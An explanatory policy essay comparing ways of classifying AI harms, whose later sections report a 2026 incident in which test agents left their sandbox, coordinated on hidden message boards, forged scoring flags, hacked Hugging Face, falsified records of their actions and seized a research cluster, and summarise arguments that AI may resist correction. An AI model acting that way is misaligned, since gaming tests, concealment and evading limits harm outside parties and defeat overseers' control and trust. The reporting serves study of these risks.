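# How AI policy sorts harms into frontier, everyday and structural, and who decides

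## What the three kinds of harm are

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the work of governments, companies and standards bodies on how people may build and use AI systems. Most proposals start from a long, varied list of possible harms, such as biased hiring software, faked videos, lost jobs and home-made biological weapons. Lawmakers and researchers therefore group the harms, and three groups recur. *Frontier threats* are possible catastrophes from the most capable AI models. *Everyday harms* are injuries that AI products and decisions already cause to identifiable people. *Structural harms* build up through markets, institutions and the distribution of power, with no single incident or culprit.

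This division is common in the debate but has no official standing. Other groupings are also in use, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer on AI legislation, uses six categories. The group a drafter has in mind matters because a law against one kind of harm may not cover the others. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) also points out that lawmakers reuse legal definitions from one text to the next, and that the definitions then carry over into enforcement, where careless scoping has unintended effects.

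### Harm, risk and taxonomy

A harm is damage or loss to a person, group, institution or environment. A risk combines the chance of a harm with its size, so a tiny chance of a huge loss can be as great a risk as a nearly certain modest loss. A taxonomy is a classification with a stated rule for sorting.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counts a bad outcome as an AI harm when four elements are present: an AI system, an affected entity (a person, company, group or place), a harm that has happened or might happen, and a link between the system's behaviour and that harm. If a child picks up a phone with a built-in AI assistant and dials an expensive number at random, the bill is not an AI harm, because the AI had no part in it. A recruitment tool that uses applicants' names to recommend candidates, and discriminates in doing so, does meet the test.

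CSET then sorts harms by whether they have happened and how direct the evidence is. An occurred harm has already happened. A probable harm has not, but the system is in use, it has a known weakness, and particular people are exposed to it. An implied harm rests on indirect evidence. In a 2020 study, for example, researchers trained a diagnostic AI on X-ray datasets that developers commonly use, and it under-diagnosed patients from some groups. They did not examine any system known to be in use, so their results make harm to real patients credible but do not show that it happened. A speculative harm depends on a system or capability that does not exist. CSET's example is an AI accidentally launching American nuclear weapons, which no AI system controls.

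The difference between a harm and a risk also matters politically. Someone who has been denied a loan or lost a child can go to a court, a newspaper or a legislator, and can often name the company responsible. A risk has not yet produced anyone with such a complaint, so the public has to decide whether to believe the people forecasting it. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) accuse companies of exploiting this difference by talking about speculative risks, which lets them take part in the discussion of AI safety without committing to anything about the damage their products do now. Pownall and Kanayama write for AIAAIC, a project that records AI incidents, and they make this charge as advocates, without evidence of what any particular company intended. Their criticism of the muddled vocabulary is better supported. For instance, a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes"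 as a harm, though a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong.

CSET also wants safeguards against speculative harms, because a government that acts only where it can see a victim will be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

### Three different tests

The frontier category covers catastrophic threats from frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. The threats include help with a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign document for a liability law, describes failures that could cause mass casualties or cripple critical infrastructure, with losses too large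 for any victim or insurer to absorb.

A harm counts as everyday if AI is already hurting someone. Many documents call these "societal harms", which is confusing because structural harms are societal too. The technology behind them can be simple. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes automated decision systems as relatively simple tools that make predictions from historical data to guide decisions in specific contexts. It distinguishes them from frontier models by capability, purpose and how they fail. Everyday harms can also be large. CSET recounts how the Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. Immigrant families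 suffered most because the system treated a second nationality as a high risk factor.

Structural harms are defined by how they arise. AI causes them by changing prices, incentives or the balance of power, and they would occur even if every system worked as its makers intended.

The three categories rest on different tests, of scale, victims and cause, and one event can pass all of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) shows this overlap in its opening lines, which list inequality from biased outputs, a standard everyday harm, alongside offensive cyber capabilities as risks of frontier AI. By the definition above, the three-part division is not strictly a taxonomy, because it has no single rule for sorting. It also leaves gaps. The X-ray system that probably misses disease in some patients fits none of the three groups, because it is not a catastrophe, has no known victim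 and needs no market mechanism to do its damage.

### Where the structural category came from

The structural category can be traced fairly clearly to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. *Thinking About Risks From AI* objected that both labels draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They suggest stopping or deterring the culprit in cases of misuse, and more careful engineers or sturdier systems in cases of accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

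Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural harm with the railways before the First World War. According to one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them saw as defensive. If that account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though the trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons. They also classed monopoly, the displacement of labour and the erosion of privacy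 as structural.

Existing institutions also influence AI. Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. CSET uses the same crash as its example of an occurred harm but attributes it to the AI model, which struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognized the victim late. Both accounts can be true, but CSET's points to better software as the remedy, while the other points to different incentives.

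Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two. Later writers often treat it as a category that includes some risks and excludes others, which is harder to defend. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that one could reserve the word for risks where structural causes are especially important, but that the category would then have vague boundaries. The 2019 division also differs from the one in today's policy debate, and the two share only the structural part. Accidents and misuse can be either frontier threats or everyday harms, since a deepfake scam and an engineered epidemic are both misuse.

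### How a harm reaches the political agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, come up for decision by lawmakers. Governments have limited attention and resources, so only some problems can get onto their agendas, according to Signé (2026) in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of who gains from this selection. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, but only a handful become significant. Institutions do much of the selecting, and a sure way to stifle a conflict is to provide no arena for it and no agency with power over it. The outcome also depends on who takes part. When a third person joins a fight between two others, the fight changes whatever the newcomer does. The losing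 side in a private quarrel therefore has reason to appeal to public authority, while the side that expects to win has reason to keep the quarrel private. This reasoning led to his best-known claim, that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He added that intense conflicts tend to displace weaker ones. Schattschneider presented these ideas as a way of looking at politics that nobody could prove.

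John Kingdon and Deborah Stone, also political scientists, studied what happens to a single issue. Kingdon distinguished a condition, which people put up with, from a problem, which they think someone should act on. According to the study guide SuperSummary, he argued that values, comparisons with other countries or groups, and the category in which people place a condition all help turn it into a problem. Officials may notice the condition through routine statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or a "focusing event" such as a disaster. Focusing events draw more attention to harms that happen all at once. An air crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. Stone introduced the causal story, an account of how a harm came about and who could have prevented it. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, lists her four types.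 A cause may be accidental (a hurricane), intentional (a company that knowingly pollutes), inadvertent (a well-meant policy with bad side effects) or mechanical, which covers things without a will of their own that humans have "designed, programmed, or trained". Each type leads people to blame someone different, or no one, and people who argue over the cause of a harm are usually arguing over who must pay for it and who gets to fix it. The two accounts of the Uber crash are causal stories.

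### Five test cases

Five cases, one of them drawn from recent events, show how far the tests for the three categories can come apart.

When a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, the harm is everyday on any reading, because there is an identifiable victim and a family that can sue. CSET requires a link between the system's behaviour and the death, which is hard to establish because the company can point to other causes in the teenager's life. If the chatbot runs on a frontier model, the harm has the same source as a frontier threat, but one death is well below catastrophe. The case also has a structural side if companies build chatbots to hold users' attention because their rivals do.

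A hiring tool that rejects older applicants also causes an everyday harm, but a much less visible one, since an applicant who hears nothing back seldom learns why. Even when a case is known, accounts of its cause can differ. Ledford (2025) recounts in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that after Amazon's experimental recruiting algorithm discriminated against women, some news reports blamed sexist input data, while others described such algorithms as better than human judgment. If most employers in an industry bought the same tool, an older worker would face the same refusal across the industry, and the harm would start to look structural.

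In July 2026, an OpenAI model working as an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, exploited a software vulnerability during internal testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, 2026). The test was meant to measure the models' cyber capabilities, according to The National's *AI model escapes and hacks another company during testing* (2026). Ten days later, ABC News published *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Such a break-in counts as a frontier threat by its source and as an instance of lost control, but not by its severity. It also meets the test for an everyday harm because the victim is a particular company. The classification has practical effects. OpenAI did not report another incident, involving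 the software repository RubyGems, to the European Union's AI Office, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that doubt over the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is the standard frontier threat and the Future of Life Institute's leading example. Nobody in this example has fallen ill yet, so it is not an everyday harm. On CSET's scale it could be implied or speculative, depending on the evidence about how much existing models can help an untrained person. It may also be structural, although it looks like pure misuse, because one of the questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe list under structure is whether a technology produces dual-use capabilities (useful for both good and ill) that could easily spread.

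In the jobs case, entry-level jobs disappear across an industry. This can happen without any firm breaking the law or any system malfunctioning. Each firm hires fewer beginners because software is now cheaper, and eventually the industry has few experienced people who started at entry level. This makes it the clearest structural harm of the five, and the hardest to record. Ledford searched two public trackers of AI incidents for harms to workers. In the AI Incident Database, 57 of 721 incidents concerned labour, after Ledford excluded harms that had not yet occurred. In the tracker run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, 35% of the incidents involving workers were labelled "future threat", compared with 25% of all incidents. Both trackers depend on news reports, which rarely cover vacancies that employers never advertise, so low counts of this kind are a poor measure of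 how much work AI has displaced.

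## How the main classifications sort the same cases

Researchers, governments and companies have published dozens of classifications of AI harm, and their terms rarely match. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 of these classifications and extracts 1,725 risks from them. "Privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. Some of the better-known classifications sort harms by their cause, some by the damage they do, and one by whether a government or company has already written a rule about them.

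### Sorting by cause

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed, under a mandate from the governments that attended an AI summit at Bletchley in Britain. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the report sorts risks by intent and function. A risk counts as malicious use if someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, and as a malfunction if a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use.

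IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* lists the risks in each group. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. The systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's ability to make their own informed decisions. "Systemic risk" in this sense is close to structural harm, but in EU law it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. An AI model's help with a biological weapon could therefore count as a systemic risk under EU law and as malicious use in Bengio and colleagues' classification.

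The first two groups match misuse and accidents, the categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow in 2019, and the third resembles the structural perspective they proposed. Catastrophe has no group of its own. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* notes that deepfakes, which fraudsters increasingly use, are in the same group as biological and chemical risks. Loss of control is in the same group as a chatbot that gives misleading information.

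One of the two taxonomies in the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues' database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks only by cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them by whether the risk came from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system, whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each category also has an "other" option. Humans account for 38% of the risks and AI systems for 42%. These percentages reflect which risks were included in 74 frameworks, so they are a poor measure of how often either one causes harm.

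The repository's second taxonomy sorts risks by subject into 24 subdomains under seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The repository began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks and reached its fourth version in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

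The seven domains do not follow a single rule. "Discrimination" is a kind of damage, "malicious actors" are culprits, and the last domain covers defects in the system, so one risk can belong in two of them. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the definitions and had it re-sort the repository's risks. It agreed with the human coders 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were not clear errors. One entry described someone using an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The human coders had filed it under system safety, while GPT-4o chose malicious actors.

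### Sorting by damage

CSET's framework is stricter because it is meant for people who record incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires the four elements described earlier, and the link between system and harm exists only if the harm would not have occurred had the AI been absent or behaved differently. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, although AI ran the train.

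The framework then divides harms into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as an injury, lost money or damaged property. Intangible harms include biased treatment, loss of privacy and violations of civil rights. The framework calls a harm that has happened a "harm event" and one that might happen a "harm issue". Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, which is an especially urgent kind of harm issue. If the junction is empty, it is an ordinary harm issue.

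The framework has no fixed number of categories, since users add their own. CSET's annotators tried their definitions on about 100 incidents. They agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and whether this harmed the fans or the referee is a matter of opinion.

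*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms by type and leaves out their causes. Written for the incident project AIAAIC, it has nine harm types, from loss of autonomy to environmental damage, with 69 specific harms beneath them. Volunteers tested drafts on 39 real incidents, compared more than 1,000 annotations and revised the definitions they had disagreed on. An annotator can attach several harms to one incident and marks each as actual or potential. The group meant to cover only near-term, documented harms, but the list includes some catastrophes. "Loss of life" includes extinction, and the definition of violence and armed conflict mentions biological weapons.

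Justin Curl and Alan Rozenshtein wrote the Institute for Law & AI's six categories for lawmakers. The categories are misinformation and disinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm and inequality from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. The obstacles to legislation differ by category. States can adapt existing privacy laws to AI, for example, while lawmakers writing a law against bias have to choose among at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible.

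Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that their six categories overlap and leave some harms out. In algorithmic pricing, a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. This fits three of the categories because it can invade privacy, raise prices and disadvantage people of a particular race or religion. Environmental damage and copyright disputes fit none, because the list covers only harms from using AI, not from making it.

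The AI developer Anthropic also sorts harms by the type of damage. Its harm framework, published in 2025, covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and harms to individual autonomy. Anthropic deals with catastrophic risks in a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Frontier harms therefore have their own policy, while the harm framework covers both everyday and structural harms.

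### Sorting by existing rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is based on existing policies. Researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech and elsewhere read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers, line by line and noted every risk they mentioned. They grouped the resulting 314 categories into 45 broader ones, then 16, and finally four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

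The result is a good guide to what rule-makers had thought of by 2024, but a poor guide to what is dangerous. The researchers point out that some entries from Chinese rules, such as "undermining national unity", amount to censorship. They also left out documents like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which guide a company's decision to release a model, because they wanted only the uses that companies legally prohibit. Much of what developers have written about catastrophic risk is therefore missing. The company policies they did include cover risks unevenly. Of the 13 sets the researchers grouped these policies into, more than ten mentioned each main kind of attack on computer security, but only six discussed AI operating systems unsafely on its own.

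### Frontier as a kind of technology

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) puts structural harms inside the frontier category. It divides the risks of frontier AI into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structural risks, and catastrophic and existential risks. Information integrity concerns false or synthetic content, and critical systems are those that run infrastructure, public services and important decisions.

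The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a computing power threshold, and includes agents and robots built on frontier models. "Frontier" therefore describes the technology, and any harm from that technology counts as frontier, including lost jobs. The term "frontier threat" also depends on the size of the harm.

### The five cases in six classifications

The table applies the definitions in six of these classifications to the five test cases. A semicolon separates harms that count together, and "or" means that a case could go in either of two places.

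| Classification | Chatbot encourages a suicide | Hiring tool rejects older applicants | Model breaks into another company during testing | Model helps a novice make a pathogen | Entry-level jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative (domains) | Toxic content, or overreliance | Unfair discrimination | AI pursuing its own goals, or dangerous capabilities | Weapons and mass harm, or dangerous capabilities | Inequality and decline in employment quality |
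| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, or systemic risk | Malfunction if the tool uses a general-purpose model; otherwise none | Malfunction | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Tangible harm event, if the link holds | Intangible (biased treatment); tangible (lost pay) | Harm event; type depends on the losses | Harm issue at most | None |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Loss of life; any psychological harm | Discrimination; lost opportunity | Damage to business operations; lost confidentiality | Potential loss of life; potential damage to public health | Job loss; lost livelihood |
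| Institute for Law & AI | Psychological harm | Bias in automated decisions | Security threat, or none | Security threat | Economic harm and inequality |
| World Internet Conference | Social cognition and structural | None, unless the tool uses a frontier model | Catastrophic and existential | Misuse and crime, or catastrophic and existential | Social cognition and structural |

The hiring tool is the easiest case to classify, and four of the six classifications treat it as some form of discrimination. Hoffmann and Frase would also count a tangible harm, because their definition of financial loss includes failing to get money as well as losing it. But Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, and the World Internet Conference covers only frontier AI, so both exclude a simple program that scores applicants against a firm's past hires, regardless of how many people it rejects.

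The chatbot case falls into the widest range of categories. MIT's subdomain for toxic content includes advice and encouragement to harmful action, while its subdomain for overreliance covers emotional dependence on an AI system, and a teenager's death could involve both. The International AI Safety Report discusses AI companion apps under human autonomy, a systemic risk, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The World Internet Conference discusses companionship and emotional dependence under social cognition and structural risks. So a harm with a named victim, which is everyday in the three-part division, can be classed as systemic or structural when the classifier considers the long habit of use preceding it.

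The break-in is hard to classify because the classifications are mostly designed for cyberattacks by humans. MIT puts its cyberattack subdomain under malicious actors, but nobody was using OpenAI's model to attack Hugging Face. Under MIT's causal taxonomy, an AI system caused the harm before deployment, arguably intentionally, since the test is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The World Internet Conference cites the incident in its discussion of catastrophic and existential risks. Under the Institute for Law & AI's classification, it looks like a security threat, but it happened while OpenAI was still testing the model. If testing is part of making AI, the six categories don't cover the case.

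The pathogen case could fit either of two MIT subdomains, one for people who use AI to develop weapons and one for AI systems with capabilities that could cause mass harm. Hoffmann and Frase's framework could classify it as a harm issue at most, and only if there was a reasonable probability of harm.

Lost entry-level jobs have an obvious place in five classifications but not in Hoffmann and Frase's framework. South Korean figures show how hard it is to attribute such losses to AI. Employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, according to Bank of Korea research cited by the World Internet Conference. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, yet their employment of people in their fifties rose. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, so the pattern is suggestive but does not establish that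 any particular job would have survived without AI. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern in the International AI Safety Report, with falling demand for beginners in creative professions but possibly no fall in overall employment.

Records that others build on CSET's work share this gap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates incidents in its *AI Incident Tracker* on 13 categories of harm, ten of them from CSET's taxonomy, and warns that the tracker does not capture diffuse harms such as labour displacement. MIT therefore lists lost jobs in its repository of risks but cannot count them in its tracker of incidents. CSET's strict definition also excludes some events that make the news, so the AI Incident Database publishes separate charts for all its incidents and for those that meet the definition.

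### Differences of wording and differences over who should act

Some of the disagreements in the table are only about words. Bengio and colleagues call job losses "systemic", the World Internet Conference calls them "structural", MIT "socioeconomic", Abercrombie and colleagues "societal and cultural", and the Institute for Law & AI "economic". They all mean much the same thing, and a government could respond in the same way under any of these names. The labels can still mislead readers who assume they mean the same thing in every document. AI Governance Tracker tags loss of control as "structural" and effects on the labour market as "societal", and neither tag matches how the three-part division sorts these harms.

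The difference between the two meanings of "frontier" is also only a matter of wording until someone writes one of them into an institution's remit. An office for frontier AI risks would have to deal with youth unemployment under the World Internet Conference's definition, but could limit itself to possible catastrophes under the narrower one.

Other differences affect who is expected to act. If the pathogen case is classed as misuse, attention goes first to the person who asked for help and the police who might catch them, whereas classing it as a dangerous capability directs attention to the developer, who could test the model before release and hold it back. The World Internet Conference recommends such testing wherever the consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, even though it lists access to dangerous knowledge under misuse.

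In the chatbot case, calling the death a malfunction or a matter of toxic content suggests that the developer should correct what the model says. Calling it overreliance raises questions about the product's design, including features that keep a lonely user talking, even though each message might look harmless on its own. Calling it a structural risk could lead to the slowest response. For harms that build up gradually, the World Internet Conference proposes long-term monitoring and timely adjustments, which would do little for the family of a teenager who has already died. The Conference does allow different responses to risks in the same area, so the label need not determine the response.

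A category makes one remedy seem natural without ruling out the others, much as Stone's causal stories do. Bengio and colleagues leave the remedy to governments. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

Curl and Rozenshtein handle the problem best, because they separate the harm from the actor. After naming a harm, a lawmaker decides which of seven kinds of actor, from chip makers and cloud providers to model developers and end users, is best placed to prevent it. They warn that rules aimed further up this chain are blunter. Restricting chips, for example, would affect harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. Under their approach, a lawmaker who calls the pathogen case a security threat must still justify placing the duty on the cloud provider, the developer or the user.

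## The case for giving frontier threats their own category

Some people would remove the pathogen case from the general list of harms and write a separate law for it. They include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report; the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco; and the sponsors of several bills in Congress. Leaders of frontier AI companies have made similar arguments. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Four of Anthropic's leaders signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, warned Congress that year that within two or three years AI could make it possible to create biological weapons.

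The case for a separate frontier category has four premises: some harms are too large or too permanent to learn from afterwards; lawsuits after the event can neither deter such harms nor pay for them; only a few actors can cause them; and a narrow law is easier to pass and enforce than a broad one.

### The four premises

Most safety rules come from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators study what happened and regulators change the rules to make later aircraft safer. This method fails if the first accident is an epidemic that nobody can stop. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to a disaster on that scale, one of which is misuse or accident. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons.

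The other route is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The argument is that nobody can specify exactly what people want, so the system's goal will be slightly wrong. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it may resist correction. If it has also become far more capable than people, they will probably fail to stop it. Each step is open to doubt, and the last assumes AI well beyond human ability. Misuse doesn't require AI that capable, so someone who rejects the second route can still accept the premise.

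The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the sum it can pay in damages. A firm with $10 billion in assets would lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one, so liability for the larger disaster gives it no extra reason to be careful. An essay in Lawfare gives three reasons why frontier companies underinvest in safety: this "judgment-proof problem", the race between companies, and the slow pace of regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the race as a vicious cycle, in which looser safety commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

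Insurance normally covers losses that a company cannot. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that private insurers cannot absorb catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once. It calls for a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents. Lawfare's essay proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

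All three proposals keep liability and repair it, so the premise is weaker than it first sounds. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) points out that insurers can also demand audits and safety standards before they cover a client, although sceptics reply that insured companies take more risks. But each scheme has to define the losses that trigger it, so even people who would rely on liability need a separate category for catastrophe.

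Recent evidence has most weakened the claim that few actors can cause these harms. A law on frontier models has to reach only a handful of developers, whereas a law on hiring tools has to reach every employer that uses one. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports findings from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. Their safeguards are easy to remove because no company controls access. The institute cautioned that open models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. If they do, a law that covers a few leading companies would give everyone else some months to prepare, which is useful but much less than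 control over who has the capability.

California, New York and Illinois already have laws aimed at frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, has a sponsor from each party. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) argues for narrow laws on practical grounds, because a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than a page of voluntary principles. Voluntary promises have held up badly, as Axios reported in July in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in October, and the state laws alone don't show that a broader bill would have failed.

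### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one of the five test cases, is the best-documented evidence for the argument. It involved hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag". The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

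They had found ways around both restrictions weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one left a note in a software store they all used. Agents reached the internet through the same store on 26 May. In early July the agents overloaded the store, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

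Many of the agents had tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to forge the flags, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials exposed online, and the next day agents used previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data, but the attack didn't help them because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the flags.

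Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway to help the others. Some learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of the technique.

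Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test itself. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the week after 13 July, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

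The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. The three investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and a catastrophe argument depends heavily on that question. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although about 5% of the agents had run on that same model, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

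The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can get past technical barriers and attack an outsider when no human has told them to. OpenAI was also slow to notice, and its own alarm went off three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The evidence on the size of the harm is weak. The damage was limited, and OpenAI afterwards locked away the model and tightened its controls. That is ordinary learning from an accident, which is supposed to fail under the first premise. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning that the next one could be worse. That is a reasonable inference from how the agents behaved, but nobody has tested it.

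### The December cyber-range test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can measure an attacker's skill. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not deliberately plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished.

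The test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model can do, but it is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with it.

Even so, the institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general instruction. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second outside evaluator, Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class.

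The speed of the change supports the argument more than any single score does. In April 2026 a model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. Lawmakers rarely finish a bill in eight months. The price helps the argument less, because at $168 an attempt, cost will not keep the number of possible attackers small once a comparable model can be downloaded.

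### Objections and replies

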